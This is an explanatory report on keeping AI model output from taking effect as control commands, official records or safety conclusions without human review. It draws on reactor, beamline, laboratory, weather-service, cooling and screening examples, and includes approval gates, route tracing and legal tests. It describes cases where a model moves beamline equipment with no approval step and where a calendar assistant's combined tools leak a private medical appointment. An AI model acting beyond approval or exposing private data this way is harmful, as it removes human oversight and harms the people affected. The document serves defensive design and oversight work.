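# Preventing unreviewed AI output from becoming control commands or authoritative records

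## Estimates, commands, records and safety conclusions

Organisations in industry, medicine, policing and the courts use artificial intelligence (AI) models to produce estimates, forecasts, recommendations, plans and draft documents. Much of this model output is advisory, meaning that it is intended to inform a person and has no effect until that person acts on it. Designers often display advisory output with its uncertainty and the age of the data behind it, so that the reader can judge how far to rely on it. The same output can also pass unchecked into a machine that acts on it, an official file that other people trust, or a decision that some activity is safe. Preventing this is partly an engineering problem and partly a problem of how people work.

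A forecasting system for hydrogen leaks is a good example of advisory output. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe it in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, and designed it for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If gas leaks into a closed compartment, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and another forecasts how the cloud will spread. Control-room operators see a map of predicted concentrations with confidence bounds and can respond before the gas becomes flammable. On test data from a confined channel, the average error in concentration was about 0.018, nearly twice the sensors' precision of ±0.01. The last protection is an emergency shutdown that runs on conventional logic and takes no input from either model, so a wrong forecast does not stop it from closing the valves if the concentration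 reaches the lower flammability limit.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial plants, defines three grades of authority that people can give a system. An advisory system may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling in someone senior, but may not issue executable instructions to the plant. A supervised system may propose limited corrective actions for a human to approve. A constrained autonomous system may propose actions within a fixed operating range, with safety checks as hard limits. Poor evidence can reduce a system's authority during an incident, but a model cannot gain more by claiming that the situation demands it.

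### An invented reactor

In this hypothetical example, an AI model estimates that the temperature inside a chemical reactor is 182 °C, with a standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the likely error) of 3 °C. The estimate is based on sensor readings that are 6 minutes old, and the safe limit is 190 °C. The operator sees all of this on a screen.

The estimate can become a control command, an instruction that changes the state of equipment or software. Plants carry out such commands through operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The command often changes a setpoint, the target value that a controller works to hold. In the invented plant, a program that adjusts production takes in the estimate, finds 8 °C of room below the limit and raises the setpoint for the feed rate. The physical effect is hard to undo, because lowering the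 setpoint again stops the extra inflow but does not remove the material already in the vessel. If the reaction gives off heat, that material keeps heating the vessel. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, warn in guidance written with seven partner agencies that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

An authoritative record is an entry that others may rely on without rechecking it, such as a signed medical note, an official log or a court order. Suppose a script enters an AI estimate of "182 °C" in the temperature column of a reactor's log. No equipment moves, but the next shift will probably mistake the entry for a measurement, as will an engineer investigating a fault a month later. Correcting the log does not alert people who have already copied the figure or acted on it.

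Where an entry is filed also affects how much weight it gets. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) sort operational documents by trust and freshness in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI systems that help run computer networks. They class signed configuration baselines as authoritative, written procedures and support tickets as advisory, and free-form chat logs as untrusted. They advise favouring recent and authoritative sources when considering a change to the system. This advice is sensible, but it makes misfiling more serious, because an unreviewed estimate in an authoritative file will outrank better evidence in a less trusted one.

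The estimate can also become a safety conclusion, a finding that something is or is not safe enough to proceed. For example, a shift supervisor compares 182 with 190 and writes "safe to continue" in the handover note. Someone may then cancel an extra measurement that would have exposed a wrong estimate, or postpone a shutdown that would have contained its effects. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. That advice is sound, but it does not cover a human supervisor who bases a safety decision on the unchecked estimate.

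An accurate estimate does not determine what to do. Misra and colleagues describe a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a heat-producing reactor, then recommends a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement or comes too late. They therefore judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), on delegating decisions to AI within organisations, similarly separates probabilistic evidence, a recommendation and the model's self-reported confidence, and warns against combining them into a single measure of trust. For the reactor, "182 °C, give or take 3" is evidence and "raise the feed rate" is a recommendation. Even if the model reported high confidence in that recommendation, the readings would still be six minutes old.

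### What counts as review

Most organisations answer these risks by promising human review, which can mean very different amounts of work. In the strict sense, a reviewer compares the output with evidence other than the output itself and has the authority to reject it before it takes effect. For example, an operator might check that a separate thermometer agrees with the estimate before approving the higher feed rate. Studying the estimate, its uncertainty and its age, however carefully, does not count as review because all three figures come from the same system. The log doesn't show which check the operator made, since it records the same click on "accept" either way. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI output against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

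Data protection law has moved towards a similar standard for decisions about people. Part 5 of the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Data protection and privacy*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, explains meaningful involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must be able to change the decision before the organisation applies it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. These conditions apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks do not qualify. The guidance was not yet final in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

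California adopted a comparable rule on 24 July 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Under the rule, as described by the law firms Faegre Drinker (2025) and Kegler Brown, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

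Both tests determine which legal duties apply to decisions about people, but neither guarantees that a reviewer will catch an error. The strict definition of review requires more than the British text. In the reactor example, a reviewer who considers "the data on which the decision rests" could be looking at the same old readings that the model used. California's "other relevant information" comes closer to requiring independent evidence.

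The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes what happens when people approve automated outputs without properly reviewing them. Most of the employers the ICO questioned about automated recruitment tools regarded them as decision support, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. In one case study, a manager who had been trained to review every score concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, although the manager had made each of them. A high volume of applications encourages such cursory review, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

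### Uncertainty, age and the time on the screen

Uncertainty is how far the true value may be from the model's estimate or, for a statement, how likely the statement is to be wrong. Age is the time since the data behind the output were measured. People easily confuse the two because both are reasons to trust an output less.

In the invented reactor, the standard uncertainty of 3 °C applies only to the moment of measurement. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the temperature at that moment had about a 95 per cent probability of being between 176 and 188 °C. The limit is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, standard uncertainties above the estimate, so the chance that the reactor was already over 190 °C was roughly 1 in 260. In the six minutes since, a reactor that can warm by only a degree an hour will hardly have changed, but one that can warm by two degrees a minute could have reached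 194 °C, however precise the original estimate.

A forecasting model can include elapsed time in its uncertainty, as the hydrogen system of Flehmig and colleagues does by putting bounds on concentrations at future times. Those bounds are useful only when applied to the times they describe. Because a hydrogen leak evolves over seconds, a forecast is soon out of date.

An output's age also differs from the time since it appeared on a screen. The reactor display may refresh every second and still show an estimate from six-minute-old readings. Aviation has a well-documented example that involves no AI. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, warned pilots about cockpit displays of Nexrad, a weather image that combines data from many ground radars. *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (AIN, 2012) explained that the display's age indicator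 gave the age of the combined image, not of the weather data in it. The data could be as much as 20 minutes older than indicated, according to *NTSB issues safety alert on limitations of cockpit weather displays* (Wood, 2012).

The pilots' association AOPA described a crash that the NTSB cited in its warning. The last three images the pilot received should have displayed an age of one minute, but the weather they showed was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. We can't tell from this how much the age indicator influenced the pilot, but it does show that a label can give an image's age correctly when the weather in the image is several minutes older.

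### Informing a person and blocking an action

Even accurate labels would only inform the people who see them. On the reactor's screen, "± 3 °C, 6 minutes old" may persuade the operator to wait, but the program that sets the feed rate fetches only the value, 182, from a database. The log may have a column for temperature and none for uncertainty, so an engineer who opens it next month would find "182 °C" and no sign that a model produced it. The central difficulty is that a control system, a database or a later reader may receive the number without its labels, by routes that differ between workplaces.

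Sending the labels with the number helps only partly. Engineers can attach a status code, a machine-readable mark such as good, uncertain or bad that indicates whether a program may use the value. They can also record the value's provenance, meaning which model and data produced it, when, and who has changed it since. But a program that wasn't designed to check the status code will use bad values as well as good ones. An audit trail is a log, protected against alteration, of what people and systems produced, changed, approved and did. Investigators can use it to reconstruct an error, but only after the feed rate has changed.

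A barrier is a technical or procedural measure that stops output from taking effect until a stated condition is met. The simplest barrier is to deny the model write access, which is permission to change a setting or record rather than only read it. Where a system does propose changes, Bilal and colleagues call for a gate between proposal and execution that the system cannot bypass. They write the gate as a function *g*(*a*, *E*, Π, *I*) that returns only "allow" or "deny", where *a* is the proposed action, *E* the evidence collected so far, Π the organisation's policy and *I* the conditions that must always hold. For the reactor, *a* would be the higher feed rate, *E* would include the readings and their age, and *I* would include a temperature below 190 °C.

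A gate should normally fail closed, meaning it blocks the action when a check fails or cannot be completed. But blocking an action is not always safe. Although refusing to raise the feed rate leaves the reactor as it was, refusing an urgent command to cool it could cause the accident the gate was meant to prevent.

Bilal and colleagues caution that such a gate enforces only the policies and conditions its designers modelled, and that stale evidence or a faulty actuator can still defeat it. They also found that the evidence is comparatively strong for AI that reads and diagnoses, but much less complete for AI that changes configurations or acts on its own. In the invented plant, a gate that checks only whether 182 is below 190 will allow the higher feed rate.

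## Tracing where model output can go

Even a well-designed gate protects only the routes that pass through it, so an organisation first needs to know every way its model's output can reach equipment, records and safety decisions. Engineers who trace the output forward from the model find the connections they built, but they easily miss the shift worker who retypes a figure into a spreadsheet, or the department that began using a data feed last year.

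It is usually easier to trace back from the effects than forward from the model's output, because nobody keeps a list of all the ways people use a number on a screen. In contrast, a control system has a register of the channels that accept commands, a database has a fixed set of fields, and a decision that something is safe often ends in a signed form.

### Working backwards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in aircraft and other complex systems, already traces dangerous commands back to their causes. In John Thomas's chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, the analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the conditions that could cause them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst next lists the commands that would be dangerous in a given situation and works out why a controller might issue each one. The controller may have received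 a bad instruction from another controller, or it may have an inaccurate model of the process. For example, an aircraft's wheel-speed signal may drop briefly to zero during anti-skid braking, so that the automatic brake controller treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. STPA analyzes people in the same way as machines, which is useful here because many of the routes that model output can take go through a person.

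An organisation can adapt the method to model output in five steps:

1. List the endpoints: every channel that accepts a command, every record field that others rely on, every form that declares something safe and every outlet that publishes in the organisation's name.
2. For each endpoint, list everything that can fill it, including people, programs, imported files and default values.
3. Ask where each of those gets its content, and keep asking until the trail ends at a measuring instrument, a person's own observation or a model.
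4. If it ends at a model, note which labels (uncertainty, age, status code, provenance) are still attached at each step.
5. Mark the point, if there is one, where someone reviews the output in the strict sense.

In the invented reactor, the operator and the program that adjusts production can both change the feed-rate setpoint. The program takes the temperature from the plant database, which takes it from the AI model. This route has no point to mark in step 5, so it is unreviewed.

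Under STPA, a missing or late command can also be unsafe. The emergency cooling command belongs on the reactor's list even if no AI program can send it, because an operator who sees a reassuring 182 °C may decide not to send it.

Large sites can't trace every channel separately. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems at the Advanced Photon Source, a US research facility that produces intense X-rays. Its accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels. Analysts can make such a system manageable by starting from losses, grouping channels by the harm each could do and tracing the worst groups first. However, they may never examine a route through a channel they wrongly considered harmless.

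Model output needs to be traced into safety documents as well as equipment. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models to write hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logged and a report that the software emails while validation errors remain unresolved. Both arise in the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them. The email function is an endpoint as this report uses the term, and someone who traced output only to the signed form would miss it.

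### Five routes from the screen to an effect

The most direct route is for a program to send the model's output to a machine or a file. The command it uses may have no room for labels. Many particle accelerators run on EPICS, a control system whose basic write command is `caput`. *CA Commands*, a training page from the Paul Scherrer Institut, a Swiss research centre, shows the command with only a record name and a value. A programmer who also wanted to send the value's uncertainty and age, such as "± 3 °C, 6 minutes old", would need a separate channel.

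A pre-filled field involves a person only slightly, because the form opens with the model's value already entered and the user accepts it by saving the form. Thomas warns of a related fault in automatic controllers, which may assume a default value when they don't receive the information they need. Anyone tracing model output through a form should therefore check what the field will contain if the user does nothing.

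People can copy a value by hand between systems that aren't connected. Someone reads 182 on a screen and types it into a handover note, usually without its uncertainty or age. Software defaults can make this omission more likely. According to the EPICS documentation, the standard read command prints only a name and a value unless the user adds an option to show the timestamp and alarm status. Copying can also make one source look like several. Du and colleagues point out that when several AI workers repeat an interpretation from one logbook entry, they do not independently corroborate it. The same is true of people, so a reviewer who finds 182 in the log, the handover note and an email may have found one estimate three times.

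A second system may read the output as ordinary data. In the reactor example, a maintenance program could use the logged temperature to decide when the vessel needs inspection. In medicine, software that reads only the diagnosis can invite a patient to screening because of a false diabetes entry. This route is hard to trace starting from the model because the people who run the second system may not know that a model is involved.

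When an organisation publishes model output under an official name, the output reaches outside readers who generally cannot inspect the data behind it and trust the publisher instead.

The table follows the reactor estimate along each route, assuming that nobody has taken special care to preserve its labels.

| Route | What happens in the invented plant | Uncertainty (± 3 °C) | Age (6 minutes) | Origin (AI model) |
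|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | The production program reads 182 and raises the feed rate | Lost | Lost | Lost; the command log names the program |
| Pre-filled field | The log form opens with 182 and the operator saves it | Lost | Replaced by the time of saving | Replaced by the operator's name |
| Copying by hand | The supervisor writes "182, safe to continue" | Lost | Replaced by the time of the note | Replaced by the supervisor's name |
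| Second system | The maintenance program imports 182 and postpones an inspection | Lost | Replaced by the time of import | Replaced by "plant database" |
| Publication | The company tells neighbours that the reactor is at a normal 182 °C | Lost | Replaced by the date of the notice | Replaced by the company's name |

The replacements are more troublesome than the gaps, because a reader may ask about a missing time but has little reason to question the operator's name and a time from one minute ago.

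### The forecast for Whata Bod

Model output can also be published, as happened in January 2026 when the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* page dates the event to 3 January. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the stronger gusts, but neither place exists. The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map for the forecast, as Mellen reported for the Washington Post in *'Whata Bod'*.

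The agency said it had corrected the map quickly. The post went up on a Saturday and came down the following Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* described the replacement as seemingly still AI-generated, but with fewer errors.

Nothing in the agency's statement suggests that AI produced the wind figures. The false place names came in through a drawing tool, so someone tracing the output of the Weather Service's forecasting models would probably have missed this route. Working backwards from the post would have meant asking where each part of the picture came from, including the place names.

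The agency had procedures that might have helped. John Sokich, who retired in 2025 after 45 years there, told Mellen that its policy was to label experimental products and test products rigorously before they became operational. He thought the missing label was an oversight. The agency didn't commonly use AI for public-facing content but didn't prohibit it, so a local office could put an AI-drawn map under an official forecast.

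The mistake did little direct harm because the forecast winds were mild. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubted that the agency would use generative AI for a forecast with direct consequences for public safety. He may be right, but a prediction about how staff will behave would not block an evacuation map with the same fault.

### A missing approval step at the Advanced Photon Source

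Some routes are open because each part of a system relies on another part to provide the review. At the Advanced Photon Source, scientists carry out experiments at beamlines, stations where X-rays strike a sample. Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a tool server that lets an AI model operate beamline equipment through a fixed set of actions, such as reading or changing a motor's position. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which AI applications find and call such tools.

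The model's requests pass through three layers of software before they reach the motor. The first is the harness, which runs the model and passes on its requests. The second, BAIT MCP, forwards them to the third, the Bluesky Queue Server, which operates the instrument and runs measurement procedures called plans. Two of BAIT MCP's tools take effect as soon as the harness calls them: `set_device` changes a device's value, and `run_plan` starts a plan without making it wait in the queue.

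The Queue Server runs writes and plans in the same single slot, so it refuses a write while a plan is running. This prevents a model from moving a motor in the middle of a scan. The server does not detect commands that reach the hardware by another path, such as a manual `caput`. It also does not check whether anyone approved a write, so an unapproved write goes through if the slot is free.

Suppose a scientist connects a new chat program that supports MCP but has no confirmation step. The scientist asks why the image is blurred, the model infers that the sample is out of position, and the program calls `set_device`. No plan is running, so the motor moves without anyone having reviewed the command, even though every component worked as designed.

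Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that they chose it. They regard approval as a policy for the harness because that is where the operator is. If every tool server had its own approval step, the rules would differ between servers and the operator would not see them. Another reason to avoid duplicate prompts is that excessive requests for confirmation lead users to approve out of habit, as Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*.

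These are good reasons to put the prompt in the harness, but weaker reasons for the server to accept commands without proof that anyone answered the prompt. Supporting MCP does not provide that proof. The November edition of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) tells host applications to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. The July edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of interaction to the developer. Even a harness that follows this advice may offer only a button to refuse, with no independent evidence for comparison.

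The design therefore requires whoever builds a harness to add the confirmation step. Whoever runs the beamline must know which harnesses can reach the server and test that each one stops for approval. By default the server accepts connections only from its own computer, which limits how many harnesses need checking, but any program there that supports MCP can use it. The number of checks may also grow, because dozens of the facility's beamlines organise their instruments in the same standard way. One tool server can serve them all, but each new pairing of harness and beamline needs its own check.

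The facility is also developing AutoPILOT, a chat assistant inside a graphical control program. AutoPILOT can look up devices and plans but cannot change them. It drafts commands, and the user reviews each one before it is queued or run. For a facility-wide control system, Du and colleagues recommend that the services carrying out commands enforce the approval conditions themselves. The operator would still see the approval prompt, and the services would block commands from a harness that never showed it.

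### Signs of a missed route

A first list of routes will be incomplete, but administrators can find some of the missing ones by starting with service accounts, the logins that programs use. They can list every account with write access to each control system and database, then match the accounts to the listed routes. Any account left over may belong to a route that nobody traced. This comparison fails if an AI program logs in under an operator's name, which is one reason to follow the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC to give AI a logged identity distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts.

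Exports that lack fields for uncertainty, measurement time or status code deserve a similar search. They probably go to other systems, which the export's owner can usually name.

Other routes show up in network records. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and logging traffic to AI services. A program that appears in the logs but not in the inventory needs an explanation. A vendor may have added it as a feature. The agencies warn that poor vendor transparency can hide functions that make outside connections or alter engineering workflows.

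When people copy model output by hand, they leave no account or connection to trace. Investigators can instead compare the model's logged outputs with entries in fields meant for measurements. A single match on a whole number such as 182 is weak evidence, but a month of matches to the decimal place suggests that someone is copying. This comparison misses model calls that nobody logged, so it also helps to watch a shift at work and ask where the numbers in the handover note come from.

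A list of the routes model output can take may go out of date within months, because people create new routes when they combine tools. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog says that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and not on any single server. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. Each function is reasonable alone, but together they let the assistant reschedule a meeting and tell colleagues about the private medical appointment that caused the clash.

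Software can search for some of these combinations. Doshi and colleagues described the assistant's tools and data in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, and had its analyser try every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without any rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that sent private data to an outside address. With the rules added, it found none, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The search covers only the tools and labels in the description, so staff would need to run it again whenever they connect a new tool. It would also miss the supervisor who copies output by hand.

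## Deciding which outputs may take effect without review

Tracing usually finds more routes than people have time to review, and not every route needs review. The decision should be made for each route rather than for the model as a whole, because the harm from a wrong output depends on where it goes. A wrong estimate of 182 °C does more damage when it is used to set a feed rate than when it appears on a trend chart.

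Four properties of a route affect whether its outputs may take effect without review. Severity is the worst plausible effect of a wrong output. Reversibility is how completely and quickly someone could undo that effect, including in any copies of a wrong record. The time available is the period between the output appearing and the last moment when acting on it would still help. Detectability is the share of wrong outputs that an automatic check would catch using evidence that does not come from the model.

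Detectability probably deserves the most attention, because a good automatic check is the only thing on this list that can replace human review. The more severe or harder to reverse an error would be, the better that check has to be. Lack of time can rule out human review, but it doesn't make an unreviewed output safer.

### The case for leaving people out

Review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, automatic checks catch a fraction *d* of the errors, a reviewer would catch a fraction *r* of the rest, and each error that takes effect causes a loss *L*. Reviewing an output then prevents an average loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*rL*. This must exceed *C*, the loss from the review itself, which includes the reviewer's time and the harm from delay and from correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

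In an invented example, 1 per cent of outputs contain an error (*p*), automatic checks catch 90 per cent of errors (*d*), and reviewers catch 50 per cent of those that remain (*r*). People would then have to review 2,000 outputs, on average, to stop one error. Unless that error would cost more than 2,000 reviews, the organisation would do better to release the outputs without review and use the reviewers' time elsewhere. Without the automatic checks, the same reviewers would stop one error for every 200 outputs they reviewed.

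The formula works poorly for rare disasters. Few organisations know *d*, and errors tend to cluster, since one failed sensor can corrupt a hundred estimates in a row. An average also hides losses that would be unacceptable even once. For severe and irreversible effects, it makes more sense to set a maximum tolerable error rate and require evidence that the route stays below it.

Still, there is a serious argument against reviewing every output. Reviewers tire, and heavy workloads encourage cursory checks. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the manual checking of hospital test results as subjective and heavily reliant on experience, at a time when many laboratories are short of specialists.

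### Test results that nobody looks at

Many clinical laboratories already release most of their results without human review. They use autoverification, in which software checks each result against fixed rules, releases it if it passes and holds it for a specialist if it fails. The results are measurements from laboratory analysers, not AI estimates, but the laboratory must likewise decide which ones a person should review.

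*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a Beijing hospital using about 1.2 million past results. The software holds a result for review if the day's quality control has failed, or if the analyser has flagged a fault such as a clot, a bubble or too little blood. It also holds values outside the range that covers 99 per cent of the hospital's past results, and combinations of hormone levels that make little physiological sense.

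Another rule, the delta check, compares the result with the patient's last one if that is no more than 60 days old. The largest change it allows is the reference change value:

RCV = √2 × *Z* × √(*CV*ₐ² + *CV*ᵢ²)

Here *CV*ₐ is the variation the analyser introduces, *CV*ᵢ is the normal variation within one person, and *Z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The formula includes √2 because both results vary. For TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, the Beijing figures of 7.1 and 21.2 per cent give a limit of about 62 per cent. For free T4, a hormone the thyroid produces, 7.0 and 7.7 per cent give about 29 per cent. A patient's TSH could therefore rise by half in a month and still be released without review, provided it stayed within the permitted range. Çinpolat, using the same formula with a Turkish hospital's figures, set limits of 49.5 per cent for TSH and 16.5 per cent for free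 T4, so one hospital may release a change that the other would hold. The delta check cannot be used for new patients because they have no earlier result.

*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* notes that faults such as a sampling error or interference from a drug can break the normal relations between test results without making any of them extreme. Çinpolat's system therefore compares related tests. For instance, very high potassium with low calcium suggests that an additive called EDTA has contaminated the sample. If the software holds a result, any repeat of that test also goes to a specialist, whatever the repeat shows, so staff can't rerun a sample until it passes.

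Laboratories validate the rules before relying on them. Gao and colleagues ran 503 simulated cases and then a five-day trial, in which senior technologists checked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the software had passed and found no errors. This is encouraging, but a true error rate of 2 per cent would still produce a clean sample of that size about one time in 20. Çinpolat's validation took about six months and went test by test, with simulated values on both sides of each limit and deliberately difficult samples, some spiked with interfering substances. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021) built software to do the validation. In *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, they object that validation has mostly meant people comparing their own judgement with the autoverification system's, which is slow, subjective and hard to repeat.

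The Beijing system released 75.2 per cent of specimens in its first three months. The limits for three hormones had held back too many results, so the team widened them. The release rate rose to 77.8 per cent, and the median time to a result fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. But the follow-up was designed to measure release rates and speed, not whether the wider limits let through more errors.

*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a similar rate at another laboratory, 78.86 per cent for blood clotting tests. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* reports between 78.8 and 83.7 per cent for a measure of long-term blood sugar. These figures depend on what the laboratory counts. Çinpolat's software released 71 per cent of individual results but only 21 per cent of tubes, because a tube usually carries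 several tests. If each result passed independently, a tube with five tests would pass 18 per cent of the time. The software also saved less time, 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones.

Some recent systems replace the fixed rules with machine learning. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, trained models on a year of blood counts from a Thai hospital and tested them on 12,641 results. The hospital's rules caught 89 per cent of the results that needed review and released 46 per cent of the rest. The best model, tuned to catch 95 per cent of the results that needed review, released 81 per cent of the rest. Of the results the model would have released, 2.7 per cent needed review, compared with 9.8 per cent for the rules. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*,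 a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes an AI-assisted system in a different laboratory that passed 88.14 per cent of results in double-blind testing.

These are large improvements, although the Thai comparison used past data from a single hospital and left out the delta check. A learned gate also needs different maintenance. A laboratory can test a fixed limit with values just above and below it, but a model combines dozens of inputs, and its accuracy can drift as patients and instruments change.

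### Cooling Google's data centres

Google has let model output go straight to physical equipment. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that a system that recommended cooling settings had reduced the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. People carried out the recommendations, and operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind's 2018 post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes the model reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use and selects those that would minimise it within the safety constraints.

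Several safeguards limit how that choice can affect the equipment. The system discards actions in which the model has low confidence. Software checks the rest against limits the operators have set, and the data centre's local control system checks them again against its own limits before it acts. Operators can take back control at any time, which returns the plant to conventional rules. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Over the first nine months, the savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent.

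AI-chosen settings for server cooling are good candidates for taking effect without review. A poor setting will usually waste energy before it endangers a server, thermometers soon show the effect, and the next five-minute cycle can reverse the setting. However, if both layers of the double check read the same faulty thermometer, both may let the same bad action through.

The approach has since been used outside Google's own buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, reported live experiments at two commercial sites, where a learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

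### One radiologist or two

Removing human reviewers is much harder in breast screening than in cooling control, because a missed cancer may stay hidden for two years, while a wrong cooling command shows up within minutes. The largest screening trial so far removed only some of the human reviewers.

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the second group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

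Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with standard reading, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, including those the readers had missed, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. In the interim results, AI support had reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

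This is strong evidence for using a model to set how much review an output gets, but not for skipping review, because at least one radiologist read every scan and radiologists decided which women to call back. It also does not show that one reader alone is as good as two, since the single reader had the model's score and marks. A programme that released the lowest-scoring scans without a human reading them would need its own trial.

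### Three legal tests

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much human involvement an output needs to count as advice. Their rules serve different purposes, and none was written for reactors.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman known as OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received an insufficient score almost always refused the loan.

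The judges were concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank generally lacks the information to do so. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. As in the ICO's recruitment case, it is not enough for an employee to act after the score is produced, because the outcome depends on how far the employee relies on it. A high rate of agreement doesn't establish heavy reliance, since an accurate score would often match a careful independent judgement. A more informative measure would be how often the employee followed other evidence when it contradicted the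 score.

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends describing the method and its data in plain language and identifying any missing or corrupted inputs for the patient.

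Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from familiar measurements, but the same tool would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The agency has still not defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

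The FDA's reasoning about time is sound and applies well beyond medicine. The FDA allows software for urgent decisions, but its maker can't rely on the clinician as the safeguard and must meet the requirements for a medical device. The test is less demanding in another respect, because it depends on what a clinician could review, not on what the clinician did review.

European regulators have proposed a more direct restriction for medicine factories. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft, would add rules on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. For uses with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it accepts only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" for such work. A permitted model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces,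 so the factory has to measure how well its people do the job now. The draft also suggests considering whether a model should return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

Requiring identical outputs makes a model easier to test, but the model can still repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The draft covers accuracy separately in its testing rules. It also allows a factory to test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. The factory must then monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and may have to review every output.

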